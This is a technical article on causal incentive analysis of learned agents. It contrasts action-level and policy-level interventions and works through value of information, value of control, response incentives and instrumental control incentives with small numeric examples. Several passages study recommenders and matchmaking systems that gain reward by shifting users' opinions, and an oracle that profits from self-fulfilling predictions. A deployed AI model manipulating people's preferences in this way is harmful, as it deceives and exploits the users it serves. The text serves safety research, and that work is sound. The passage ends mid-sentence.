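# Action-level and policy-level interventions in the incentive analysis of learned agents

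## Incentive analysis and the two ways of changing an agent's choice

Incentive analysis is a method for predicting, from a diagram of causes and effects, what a trained agent will try to influence and what it will react to. It comes from research on the safety and fairness of machine learning, where designers want to know what an objective rewards before they release a system that pursues it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) work through two cases. In one, a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades, and the designers ask whether the most accurate model would react to an applicant's race. In the other, a recommender system picks posts to collect clicks, and the designers ask whether it would get more clicks by shifting the user's opinions. In both cases the analyst uses the structure of the situation to work out which behaviour scores best, without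 examining the network's internals.

Roughly, an agent gains by influencing a variable if behaving differently would change that variable and raise the agent's payoff. This definition depends heavily on what "behaving differently" means. Suppose a learned controller decides whether to charge a depot's electric vans in the evening or at night. The power supplier has fitted a forecaster to the controller's logs. Every day at noon, the supplier sets a low tariff if the forecaster predicts night charging and a high tariff if it predicts evening charging. The low tariff is worth 3 units a day to the depot, and evening charging is worth 1 because the vans are ready sooner. The controller currently charges every evening, the forecaster predicts this, and the depot earns 1 unit a day.

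Now let an engineer override the controller for one day and charge at night. The supplier has already set the tariff from the old logs, so the depot pays the dear rate and loses the early vans as well, and earns 0. Evening charging beats night charging by 1 on any given day, whatever the tariff. But suppose the engineer installs a controller that always charges at night, and the supplier refits the forecaster to the new logs. The tariff drops and the depot earns 3 a day. (The single overridden day enters the logs too, of course, but among a thousand others it hardly moves the next fit.)

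The controller gains by influencing the tariff if we compare whole policies, and the gain is large enough to reverse the choice. A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to its actions. If we compare single actions, there is no such gain, because nothing the controller does today can change today's tariff. The forecast is a fitted variable, meaning a variable outside the agent that somebody learned from the agent's policy or set in response to it. Click models and user profiles are also fitted variables when somebody builds them from behaviour that the agent has shaped.

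### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another where the first directly influences the second. In *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a garden sprinkler and the colour of the grass the next day. The sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass always turns green if the sprinkler is on, and 30% of the time if it is off, so it is green on 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51% of days. Seeing green grass should therefore raise someone's probability that the sprinkler was on from 30% to 0.30/0.51, about 59%, but painting the grass green should leave it at 30%.

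Painting the grass green is an intervention. In the notation of Judea Pearl, whose work on causality the field builds on, do(X = x) means that somebody sets X to x, regardless of what would normally determine it. Every other relationship in the model stays the same. So do(sprinkler = on) turns the grass green, but do(grass = green) has no effect on the sprinkler. Hammond and colleagues qualify the second claim, which holds "assuming no one predicts the intervention". This condition matters for the vans because a supplier who heard in advance about the engineer's override might set a different tariff, and the override would then no longer show the effect of the action alone.

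A soft intervention replaces the function that determines a variable, instead of fixing the variable's value. For example, putting the sprinkler on a new timer changes the rule for when it goes on and off. Everitt and colleagues let the new function use only the old function's inputs, while *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also allows new inputs, so adding a rain sensor would count even if the old sprinkler did not respond to rain. Under both definitions, do(X = x) is the special case in which the new function is a constant.

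A structural causal model makes these definitions exact. It moves all randomness into background variables, one for each variable in the graph, so that every variable in the graph is a deterministic function of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its own background variable. An analyst can then hold the background variables fixed, change one function, and calculate what else would have been different.

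### Adding an agent: the mouse on the ice

Researchers add an agent to such a model by using a causal influence diagram (CID), a causal graph with special nodes for decisions and for utilities, the quantities the agent maximises. The other nodes are called chance nodes. An arrow from a node into a decision node means that the agent observes that node's value before it chooses.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example small enough to compute by hand. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and makes a decision D to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position X is the side it chose with probability 0.75 and the opposite side otherwise. A piece of cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The diagram is D → X → U, with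 no arrow into D because the mouse sees neither the ice nor the cheese before it moves.

The diagram shows what influences what, but it contains no numbers. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) is a CID with a function for every node except the decision, plus probabilities for the background variables. If right is 1 and left is 0, then X equals D when the mouse keeps its footing and 1 − D when it slips, which happens with probability 0.25. U equals X when the cheese is on the right and 1 − X when it is on the left. The agent supplies the function for D, which is called the policy.

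Once the policy is in place, every node has a function, and the SCIM has become an ordinary structural causal model. Everitt and colleagues rely on this step throughout. With a policy π filled in, D is a variable like any other, and an analyst can apply do(D = d) or a soft intervention to it just as to the sprinkler. For the mouse:

E[U | do(D = right)] = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

E[U | do(D = left)] = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

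In each line, the first term covers the case where the mouse ends up on the right and finds the cheese there, and the second covers the same case on the left. An optimal policy is any policy that maximises expected utility, written E_π[U], so the optimal policy here is to go right. If p is the probability that the mouse keeps its footing and q is the probability that the cheese is on the right, the expected utility of going right exceeds that of going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 here. Going right is better when p and q are both above or both below one half, going left is better when one is above and the other below, and the two are equally good when either p or q equals one half. Kenton and colleagues list the same cases.

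Kenton and colleagues point out that a trained policy is normally frozen. If the ice changes after training, the network keeps choosing to go right, whether or not that is still the better choice. The training process does adapt, and would have produced a different policy on different ice. An incentive analysis that treats a learned agent as optimal is therefore a prediction about what training will select, and it is only as reliable as the assumption that training gets close to the optimum.

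### Three operations on the decision

An action-level intervention, do(D = d), sets one action and leaves the policy and every fitted variable unchanged. The engineer's one-day override is an example. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes the experiment that would measure its effect, in which an experimenter finds many similar agents facing the same choice, assigns each an action at random, and records what they earn. The experimenter must assign the actions from outside the system, so that nobody who predicts the agents could have foreseen the assignment.

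Rule replacement puts a new decision rule at D and leaves fitted variables unchanged. In the language above, it is a soft intervention on the decision. Kenton and colleagues come close to it in a footnote that treats an intervention on a variable as a change in how that variable is determined, with the effects confined to the variable itself. Rule replacement describes the weeks after the depot installs its night-charging controller, when the supplier is still running the forecaster it fitted to the evening logs.

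A policy-level intervention, do(Π = π'), sets the whole policy and lets every fitted variable be refitted to it. Here Π is the policy treated as a variable, which requires an extra node in the diagram (a mechanism variable) with arrows to whatever depends on the policy. MacDermott and colleagues also describe the matching experiment, which randomly assigns agents whole decision rules instead of actions. Kenton and colleagues picture the same situation repeated over many rounds. Intervening on a variable affects one round, after learning has settled, whereas intervening on how the variable is determined affects every round, so anything that learns from the rounds can adjust to the intervention.

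For the vans, starting from the controller that always charges in the evening, the operations give these results:

| Operation | What changes | Forecast | Depot's payoff per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | evening | 1 |
| Action-level intervention, do(D = night) | one day's charging | evening | 0, on that day |
| Rule replacement | the controller's rule | evening | 0 |
| Policy-level intervention, do(Π = always night) | the controller's rule and the forecaster | night | 3 |

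The action-level and rule-replacement rows agree for a general reason. When an agent makes a single decision, the value of a new rule with everything else frozen is an average of action-level results, weighted by how often the rule picks each action:

E_π'[U] = Σ_w P(w) Σ_d π'(d | w) E[U | do(D = d), w]

Here w is what the agent observes before it acts. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fact of this kind to evaluate policies from data, since the joint distribution of the outcome and the observed context under each fixed action is enough. The mouse observes nothing, so a rule that goes right with probability r earns 0.70r + 0.30(1 − r), or 0.30 + 0.40r. An average can't exceed its largest term. The best rule therefore takes the best action in each situation, and replacing the rule never overturns a ranking that action-level interventions have established. The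 same fact limits experiments on actions, because however many days the engineer randomises between evening and night, the results apply only to a depot that still has the old forecaster.

Rule replacement and a policy-level intervention come apart only through fitted variables. The joint probability of everything in the model is a product with one factor for each variable:

P_π(all variables) = π(d | observations) × Π_V P(v | parents of V)

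where the large Π_V is a product sign running over every variable V other than D. Rule replacement swaps the factor for D and nothing else. A policy-level intervention swaps that factor together with any other factor that somebody has fitted to the policy. If there are no such factors, the two operations yield the same product, and every expected utility computed from it is the same as well. This is the mouse's situation. The ice is as slippery and the cheese lies where it lies whatever rule the mouse follows, so "always go right" is worth 0.70 with or without a chance for the surroundings to adjust, and do(D = right) is worth 0.70 too. For the vans the factor for the forecast depends on the policy, and the payoff of the night rule goes from 0 to 3 when the supplier refits.

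*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a fixed environment, one that does not depend on the agent's policy, as the standard assumption in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues accept single-decision incentive analysis when nothing else adapts to the intervention, but they doubt that other agents can always be fairly modeled as not adapting. For instance, an adversary who learns that an agent has better information may become more cautious.

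Pre-policy and post-policy interventions are easy to confuse with action-level and policy-level interventions. A pre-policy intervention changes the agent's surroundings before its policy is chosen, so the agent can adapt. A post-policy intervention changes them afterwards, when it can't. Suppose the cheese is moved so that it lies on the right with probability 0.1. If this happens before the mouse settles on a policy, and the mouse knows, it goes left and still gets the cheese 70% of the time. If it happens afterwards, the mouse keeps going right and its chances fall to 30%. This distinction concerns whether the agent adapts to its surroundings, whereas the example of the vans concerns whether the surroundings adapt to the agent.

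Both interventions fit into one framework. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) studies models with several agents and lets each agent see some interventions and miss others, whereas earlier work assumed that either all agents or none saw an intervention. If the supplier's forecaster counts as a second agent, a policy-level intervention is a new charging rule that the forecaster sees, and rule replacement is the same rule hidden from it.

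### The analyst's task

The analyst has to establish whether an agent gains by influencing or responding to a variable under a given training process, and which kind of change in behaviour the answer applies to. The analyst can't determine the second part from the diagram alone, because a decision node can stand for different things. Everitt and colleagues confine their analysis to diagrams with one decision, but note that it may be the choice of an entire policy for a Markov decision process, the usual model of acting over many time steps. An arrow leads from D to the forecast if D is the choice of a charging policy, but not if D is today's charging, so the same formal definition of an incentive can give opposite results for the same depot.

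A careful analysis therefore goes in this order:

1. Read the definition of the incentive and note which intervention it uses, and on which variable.
2. Draw the diagram. Decide whether the decision node is one action or a whole policy, and mark every variable that somebody fits to the agent's behaviour.
3. Compute the verdict twice, once with the fitted variables frozen and once with them refitted to each policy under comparison.
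4. Match the two verdicts to the training process. For the vans this means finding out how often the supplier refits the forecaster, and whether the controller's training compares policies over a long enough period for the new tariff to show up in its rewards.
5. Choose which verdict to report, and state the intervention along with it.

If the fitted variables make no difference at step 3, as with the mouse, the verdicts agree and the last two steps are short.

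## Which intervention each incentive definition uses

Everitt and colleagues define four incentives. Value of information and value of control measure how much better an agent could do if its situation changed and it could then choose a new policy. Response incentives and instrumental control incentives are defined by what a change would do while an optimal policy stays fixed.

Each definition comes with a test that requires only the diagram. A diagram admits an incentive if at least one choice of functions and probabilities would produce it. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a variable fails the test, no model with that diagram has the incentive, and if it passes, at least one model does. After a pass, an analyst still needs to know the functions and probabilities to tell whether a particular model has the incentive.

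The mouse on the ice can illustrate all four definitions once the cheese has its own node, C. The diagram becomes D → X → U ← C, where D is the mouse's choice and X is its final position. The best policy is still to go right, which is worth 0.70.

### Value of information

A variable has value of information if the agent could earn more by seeing it before acting. Let V*(M) be the highest expected utility that any policy achieves in the model M, or max_π E_π[U]. Then X has value of information when

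V*(M without the arrow X → D) < V*(M with the arrow X → D)

The analyst adds an observation, and the agent chooses its policy again. If the mouse could see the cheese first, it would head for the correct side every time and fail only when it slipped, which gives 0.75. Seeing the cheese is therefore worth 0.05. The definition excludes anything downstream of the decision, because an arrow from there back to D would close a loop. (The mouse can't look up where it will end up before it moves.)

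The re-optimisation doesn't extend to fitted variables. Suppose the depot's controller could read the supplier's forecast before charging. The analyst would add an arrow from the forecast to the charging decision and search for the best charging rule, but would leave the forecaster as the supplier had fitted it to the old logs.

The test relies on d-separation, a standard way to tell from a graph which variables can carry information about others. Information can travel along a path of arrows, whichever way they point, unless something blocks it. In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), knowing B blocks the path. Where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), the path is open only if we know B or something downstream of B. X passes the test if an open path connects it to a utility node downstream of D, given the decision and everything else the agent observes.

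In the grade-prediction diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, high school affects education, and education affects the university grade. The predictor's inputs are high school and gender. High school passes the test because it connects to the grade through education. Gender fails because it has no effect on grades in this hypothetical cohort. Race also fails because high school is already an input, which blocks the only path from race to the grade.

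If every path is blocked, X gives the agent no further information about its utility, so each action has the same expected payoff whatever X is, and the agent can ignore X. The converse is harder to prove because information about utility isn't always useful. Suppose the mouse could see whether it was about to get a bonus crumb wherever it went. The crumb would raise its expected payoff equally in every direction, so seeing it wouldn't help the mouse choose. Everitt and colleagues therefore construct, for any diagram with an unblocked path, a model in which seeing X changes the payoff the agent can achieve.

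An observation that fails the test is called nonrequisite. Deleting the arrows from all nonrequisite observations into D gives the minimal reduction of the diagram. This doesn't lower the expected utility the agent can achieve, because replacing the nonrequisite observations in any optimal policy's input with one fixed, possible value gives a policy that ignores them and is still optimal. The tests for value of control and for response incentives both start from the minimal reduction.

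### Value of control

A variable has positive value of control if the agent could earn more by also choosing how that variable is determined:

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g^X} E_π[U_{g^X}]

Here g^X is a soft intervention, which replaces the function for X with a new one that has the same inputs, and U_{g^X} is the utility under that new function. The agent chooses π and g^X together, so the policy can adapt to the new function.

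The best function for the mouse's position puts the mouse on the right whatever it chose. The mouse then finds the cheese whenever the cheese is on the right, so the value of control over the mouse's position is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. The best function for the cheese's position always puts the cheese on the right, where the mouse reaches it 75% of the time, so the value of control over the cheese's position is 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05.

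The mouse can't remove the ice or move the cheese. Value of control measures what such powers would be worth to an agent, whether or not it has them. Everitt and colleagues find that in the diagram of a recommender that picks posts to collect clicks, every node except the decision admits positive value of control. This includes the opinions the user held before seeing any posts, which the recommender can't change.

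The graphical test is whether a directed path, one that follows the arrows, leads from X to a utility node in the minimal reduction. Without such a path, a change at X could affect the agent's utility only through an observation that the agent can ignore without losing utility. If there is a path, the change may raise utility directly or improve what the agent observes before it acts.

In the proof, Everitt and colleagues treat installing a policy and then changing the function at X as equivalent to doing the two in reverse order. The equivalence holds because neither the old function nor the new one takes the policy as an input. It would not hold for a fitted variable such as the supplier's forecaster, which predicts evening charging if the supplier fits it before the night controller arrives and night charging if the supplier fits it afterwards.

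### Response incentives

A policy responds to a variable X if forcing X to some value would change what the agent does, in at least one possible state of the background variables. Writing ε for that state, D(ε) for the action the agent actually takes, and D_x(ε) for its action under do(X = x), the condition is

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some x and some ε

X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. To check whether a policy responds, the analyst sets X by an ordinary intervention and keeps the policy fixed. For example, if X is a forecast that the agent observes, do(X = x) changes one forecast without changing the forecaster.

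A response incentive requires every optimal policy to respond to the variable. This strong requirement excludes cases where some optimal policies react to irrelevant details because doing so doesn't lower their expected utility. A designer could replace any of those policies with an optimal policy that doesn't react, whereas no such replacement exists when there is a response incentive. Everitt and colleagues point out that this can be desirable, for instance when the variable is a shutdown button.

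The test is whether the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D. If it doesn't, X cannot affect the action of an optimal policy that ignores useless observations. If it does, Everitt and colleagues build a model in which the agent depends on that path. In a simplified version, a hidden variable S is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent earns S × D, so its best action is to match S. It sees only W = X × S, and X is normally 1, so an agent that copies W earns 1 every time. If an intervention sets X to 0, W is 0 whatever S is, and the agent's action can match S no better than chance. Every optimal policy matched S perfectly before the intervention, so every optimal policy must have changed its action in some cases.

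Nothing has a response incentive in the mouse's diagram, because no arrow leads into D. A mouse retrained after the cheese has moved would still change sides, but the definition of a response incentive doesn't cover this change, because it compares D_x(ε) with D(ε), which are two actions of the same policy. To cover retraining, D would have to represent the choice of a whole policy, and the diagram would have to include what the training process observes as inputs to D.

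#### The link to counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues introduced counterfactual fairness in 2017 as a standard for decisions about people. A policy meets it for a sensitive attribute A if changing the attribute would leave the distribution of decisions the same:

Pr_π(D_{a'} = d | pa, a) = Pr_π(D = d | pa, a)

Here pa is what the model observed about a person, a is the person's actual attribute, and a' is any alternative. The left side is the probability of decision d had the attribute been a', with any resulting changes to the person's school or record.

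Everitt and colleagues prove that A has a response incentive exactly when no optimal policy is counterfactually fair towards it. If A has no response incentive, some optimal policy never changes its decision when A changes, and that policy is fair. Conversely, suppose some optimal policy is fair. If it randomises, a person's decision might still differ when A changes, even though the probabilities stay the same. They therefore put the possible decisions in a fixed order and define a new policy that always takes the first one the fair policy might have taken. This new policy is still optimal and doesn't respond to A, so A has no response incentive.

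This test is narrower than the one from Kusner and colleagues, in which a decision can be unfair with respect to an attribute only if the attribute is upstream of the decision. Race and gender are both upstream of the predicted grade, so under the earlier test a predictor could be unfair about either, but only race admits a response incentive, through the applicant's high school. A university could remove this incentive by withholding the high school from the predictor, although the predictor would then lose useful information.

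The same redesign shows why an analyst shouldn't use value of information as a substitute. While the predictor has the applicant's high school as an input, adding race would not improve its predictions, so race has no value of information. Optimal predictions can still depend on race through the school. Once the redesign removes the school, adding race would improve the predictions, so race has value of information, but the predictor has no remaining input through which race could influence them.

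### Instrumental control incentives

An instrumental control incentive on X depends on whether X affects the agent's utility and whether the agent's decision can change X. Its formula uses a nested counterfactual, U_{X_d}. To compute it, the analyst finds the value X would take under do(D = d), then sets X to that value in the model while the agent still takes the action its policy selects. The alternative action d therefore affects utility only through X.

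X has an instrumental control incentive, in a situation where the agent observes pa, if for all optimal policies π*

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa]

This is an action-level intervention with all but one of its routes closed off. The policy stays fixed, and so does every fitted variable.

For the mouse, D affects U only through X, so blocking other paths has no effect. The optimal policy gives 0.70, while substituting the position that results from going left gives 0.30. Because these values differ, there is a control incentive on position.

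The routes do differ in an example from a commenter on Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives*, a post about recommender systems. A recommender suggests five posts in turn, and a user who doesn't click a suggestion leaves. The user clicks each cat post with probability 0.5. The user clicks the first panda post with probability 0.4, but anyone who clicks it comes to love pandas and clicks every later panda post. Five cat posts get 0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5⁵, or about 0.97 expected clicks. Five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the recommender does best by showing pandas.

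| Quantity | Posts shown | User's opinions | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy, E[U] | pandas | changed by pandas | 2.00 |
| Action-level intervention, do(D = cats) | cats | unchanged | 0.97 |
| Nested counterfactual, U_{X_d} with d = cats | pandas | unchanged | 0.66 |

The last row gives the clicks on panda posts from a user whose liking for pandas never grows, 0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4⁵. This total differs from 2, so the user's opinion has an instrumental control incentive. The gap is large enough that the panda posts would do worse than the cat posts without the change of opinion.

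Everitt and colleagues don't state in their published definition whether the inequality must hold for some alternative action d or for all of them. It can only be required for some d, because d could be the action that a deterministic optimal policy already takes, and then the two sides are equal. Their proof of the graphical test also establishes the inequality for just one d. An earlier version in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explicitly requires that, for every optimal policy, the two sides differ in some situation for some d.

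The order in which the policy and the alternative decision d are fixed matters when several policies are optimal. Suppose a machine returns exactly the coin you put in, so inserting a coin and walking away are both optimal, with a net payoff of 0. If your policy is to insert and only the payout responds as though you had walked away, you lose the coin and get nothing. You get a free coin if your policy is to walk away and only the payout responds as though you had inserted one. Each policy has an alternative that changes the net payoff, so the payout has a control incentive under the 2020 wording. An analyst who fixed d first would conclude that there was no incentive, because no single alternative changes the net payoff under both policies.

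The test on the diagram is the simplest of the four. X passes if a directed path runs from D to a utility node through X. If no directed path runs from D to X, then X_d is the same as X, and if none runs from X to a utility node, changing X doesn't affect the payoff. If the full path exists, the incentive is present in a model where each variable on the path copies the one before it. Whether it is present in a particular model depends on that model's functions. For example, if the ice is so slippery that the mouse is equally likely to end up on either side, the path D → X → U remains, but both sides of the inequality equal 0.5, so there is no incentive.

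The definition of a control incentive also excludes side effects. Every optimal mouse leaves footprints on the way to the right-hand square, but the footprints don't affect whether it gets the cheese, so there is no control incentive on them.

### The policy is never an input

All four definitions share a limit that comes from the model underneath them. In a SCIM, only a variable's parents and its own background noise feed into its function. Everitt and colleagues write the model M with a policy π filled in as

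M_π = ⟨E, V, F ∪ {π}, P⟩

where E is the set of background variables, V the other variables, F the functions and P the probabilities of the background variables. The policy joins the list of functions, and nothing else on the right-hand side changes with it. Any variable that isn't downstream of D therefore has the same distribution under every policy.

Even the definitions that let the agent choose again compare policies by rule replacement, because an analyst computing max_π E_π[U] puts each candidate policy into the same F and P. The two definitions with a fixed policy use "optimal" in the same sense. Value of control therefore re-optimises the policy but does not account for how anything that somebody fits to the policy would adapt.

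Adding an arrow from today's action to the fitted variable doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one controller always charges in the evening, and another tosses a coin each day and happens to charge in the evening today. A supplier with a year of logs would fit different forecasters to them. But a forecast node whose only inputs are today's action and noise has the same distribution for both controllers that evening. The noise can't distinguish them, because its probabilities are the same for every policy and the randomness behind the coin toss is an input only to D.

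A variable can depend on the policy only if the diagram includes the policy as a node, either as the decision node or as a separate node beside it.

### From intervention incentives to instrumental control

The current names were settled in 2021, after two earlier attempts. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defined an observation incentive, which is the same as value of information, and an intervention incentive, which is the same as value of control. Under both definitions, the agent re-optimises. The paper also distinguished intervention incentives that help directly from those that help by improving the agent's information. For example, a system that recommends calorie intake from a fitness tracker's step count would benefit from a more active user, because activity directly improves fitness, and from better tracker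 firmware, because a more accurate step count leads to better advice.

In 2019 Everitt and colleagues applied the intervention incentive to a question-answering system that is rewarded for correct answers. If people read its predictions, the system may get more reward by making a self-fulfilling one, such as forecasting a bankruptcy that investors then bring about. To address this, Armstrong proposed the counterfactual oracle, which tosses a biased coin for each question to decide whether people read the answer. The system is rewarded for accuracy if nobody reads the answer and gets zero reward otherwise. An unread answer can't affect the world, but the intervention incentive on the state of the world remains because the system could still get more reward if it controlled that state.

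Carey and colleagues regarded this kind of result as a defect, since the definition covers outcomes the agent cannot bring about. Under the 2019 definitions, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, and a pilot has an observation incentive for altitude even when the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. They introduced the control incentive and the response incentive to describe what actually shapes an agent's decisions. Under the control incentive, the oracle whose answers nobody reads has no incentive on the state of the world, because there is no path from its answer to the world.

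When the field moved from intervention incentives to control incentives, it also switched from a soft intervention, after which the policy is chosen again, to an action-level intervention with the policy fixed. The reason for the switch was feasibility and had nothing to do with fitted variables. An analyst who compares a 2019 result with one from 2020 or later should expect some verdicts to differ because of this switch alone.

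### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

Carey and colleagues also proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. In the panda example, the predicted clicks would be 0.66 for pandas and 0.97 for cats, so the recommender would show cats. This redesign removes the control incentive because posts can no longer affect the reward by changing the user's opinions.

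Armstrong and Gorman doubt that a learned model would achieve this. Their example is a mobile game that chooses new players' opponents to sell weapons. A player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive weapon may overrate that weapon and buy it. The designers apply the redesign by rewarding the matching algorithm for purchases predicted from the player's original ranking of the weapons.

The fix works if the choice is between two equally good swords, one plain and one flashy. Either match teaches the player the same things about fighting, and a player with the original ranking would buy the cheaper sword. If the flashy sword is replaced by a mace that is just as good but needs different skills, a player who faces the mace comes to overrate it and also starts learning to use it. The new objective then requires the algorithm to predict the purchases of a player who has learned about maces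 but kept the original ranking, and it has never encountered such a player.

Two explanations then fit the algorithm's data equally well. Players may buy the mace because they rank it higher or because they know how to use it. If the algorithm learns the second explanation, resetting the ranking doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps promoting the mace. More data might include a few players of the missing kind, such as an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then base its treatment of all players on these few unusual ones.

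In the comments, a researcher who co-wrote the 2021 paper accepted that an agent may affect a variable as a side effect even without a control incentive, and gave this as the reason for the new name, "instrumental control incentive". Armstrong answered that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the agent can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The researcher agreed that there might be subtleties there.

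The objection does not affect the definition or its graphical test. If the click model predicts what the original user would have done, the incentive is gone. Armstrong and Gorman challenge the assumption that training will produce such a model, and they seem to be right about that. Carey and colleagues had warned that removing an incentive means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy for the one in question. They suggested learning the click model from users who had each seen only one post, but a commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post expected this to leave a real recommender with far too little data. If the designers train the click model on ordinary logs, it learns from people whom the recommender has already influenced. The click model then becomes a fitted variable, and the redesigned diagram has no arrow to represent that.

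### Later versions

Carey's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, keeps the 2021 definitions of response incentives and instrumental control incentives. It adds impact incentives, which cover an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence is useful to the agent or a side effect. Impact incentives address the part of the objection that the change of name only acknowledged.

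*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which Everitt co-wrote in 2026, instead defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies, so that each change in the environment can produce a new policy. In its example, a system answers questions about the weather from a station's reports and learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". A capable agent stops repeating the reading and infers the wind from the other measurements. Similarly, a mouse defined in this way changes sides when the cheese moves, which the response incentive couldn't capture. But the map doesn't make the environment's functions depend on the resulting policy, so a model that includes a forecaster fitted to that policy would still need a node for the policy.

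The table lists the four definitions from 2021. In each, fitted variables keep their original functions unless the analyst directly replaces one through g^X.

| Incentive on X | Condition | What the analyst changes | Policy | Test on the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | V*(without X → D) < V*(with X → D) | adds X to what the agent observes | chosen again | open path from X to a utility node downstream of D, given D and the other observations |
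| Value of control | max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g^X} E_π[U_{g^X}] | the function that determines X (soft intervention) | chosen again, together with g^X | directed path from X to a utility node in the minimal reduction |
| Response incentive | D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some x and ε, under every optimal policy | the value of X, by do(X = x) | fixed at each optimal policy | directed path from X to D in the minimal reduction |
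| Instrumental control incentive | E_π*[U_{X_d}] ≠ E_π*[U] given pa, for some d, under every optimal policy | the action, by do(D = d), with its effect carried only through X | fixed at each optimal policy | directed path from D through X to a utility node |

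## Drawing the diagram and checking it by experiment

All four incentive definitions take the diagram as given, and they hold a fitted variable fixed unless the policy has its own node. An analyst therefore needs to identify the fitted variables before drawing the diagram. To test whether a variable is fitted, the analyst can ask whether it would be different today if the agent had followed another policy throughout training but taken the same action today.

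The supplier's forecast depends on the depot's policy even when today's action is held fixed. If the depot had charged at night all year and then charged this evening, the forecast at noon would have been "night". If it had always charged in the evening, the forecast would have been "evening", although today's action is the same. How full the vans' batteries are at nine o'clock tonight depends only on when charging starts today, so the battery level gets an ordinary arrow from today's action. The weather doesn't depend on the depot at all, so it gets no arrow.

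The words "throughout training" matter because a forecaster takes time to adjust to a change in policy. An analyst who imagines a different policy for only the past two days will miss most fitted variables. The test also picks out some variables that aren't fitted, such as battery wear, which builds up over months of charging. Wear needs the same care in a diagram because it also depends on the policy through a route other than today's action.

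### Four ways to draw the forecast

The simplest diagram is D → U ← F, where D is today's charging, F is the forecast, and U is the payoff. There is no path from D to F, so there is no control incentive on the forecast. This diagram assumes the forecaster stays as it is now, so the result holds only until the supplier refits it.

D can instead stand for the choice of a charging policy. The supplier fits the forecaster to that policy, so the diagram gains an arrow D → F, and the forecast passes the test for a control incentive. The incentive is also present in this example, because always charging at night earns 3 but would earn 0 with the forecast that "always evening" would have produced.

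The two drawings disagree because do(D = d) is an action-level intervention in the frozen drawing and a policy-level intervention in the other.

When D is the policy, its values are whole rules, including rules that randomise or depend on what the controller sees each day. If the controller checks how many vans are back by six, that observation is an input to the rule and has no arrow into D. An arrow into D would mean that whoever selects the policy knows the variable beforehand, so a response incentive would describe the selection of the policy rather than the controller's daily behaviour. To represent a one-day override, the analyst would have to add a separate node for the action.

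With mechanism variables, one diagram can represent both interventions. D remains today's charging, and an extra node Π represents the charging rule, with an arrow Π → D. The forecast also gets an extra parent, Θ_F, which represents the fitted forecaster. The arrow Π → Θ_F represents the supplier's refitting. The analyst can then compute both do(D = night) and do(Π = always night), but must be able to measure and set the forecaster itself, and must assume that refitting settles on a definite result for each policy.

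The last option is to unroll training into successive days, with separate copies of D, F and U for each. Every day's charging enters the logs, and the logs feed the next forecaster. The policy doesn't need an arrow to the forecaster because its influence passes through actions that the supplier has recorded. However, the analyst has to specify when and how the supplier refits. Suppose that each day it predicts whichever charging time was more common over the last 30 days. One night of charging reduces the depot's earnings by 1 unit and leaves every later forecast the same. After 16 nights in a row the forecast switches, and from then on the depot earns 3 a day instead of 1. It takes eight more days to recover the 16 units lost by then, so the new policy shows a loss after a week but a gain after a month.

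Kenton and colleagues show how to fold an unrolled diagram into one with mechanism variables. Their example is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its rule in round 2 depends on what it picked and earned in round 1. They remove round 1's choice and reward and replace the path through them with a direct arrow from the reward mechanism in round 1 to the rule in round 2. Then they merge each mechanism variable in round 1 with its copy in round 2. Observing a merged variable means observing its value in round 2, while intervening on it means setting its value in both rounds. The same steps turn the path from the charging rule through the logs to the forecaster into the single arrow Π → Θ_F. The folded diagram has no time steps, so it no longer shows that the switch took 16 days.

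| Drawing | What D stands for | Payoff after the intervention | What the analyst commits to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen forecast | today's charging | do(D = night): 0 today | the current forecaster stays in use |
| Policy as the decision | the charging policy | do(D = always night): 3 a day | refitting is complete, and D covers every possible rule |
| Mechanism variables | today's charging, with Π beside it | do(D = night): 0 today; do(Π = always night): 3 a day | a way to measure and set the forecaster, and refitting that settles |
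| Unrolled days | each day's charging separately | do(D = night) on day 1: 0 that day, and later forecasts may change | a refitting schedule and a time span |

### Mechanised games

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, gave mechanism variables a general form for settings with several agents. In a mechanised game, every decision D has an extra parent Π_D for its decision rule, and every other variable V has an extra parent Θ_V for the parameters of its probability distribution. Once these extra nodes have values m, the probability of the ordinary variables is

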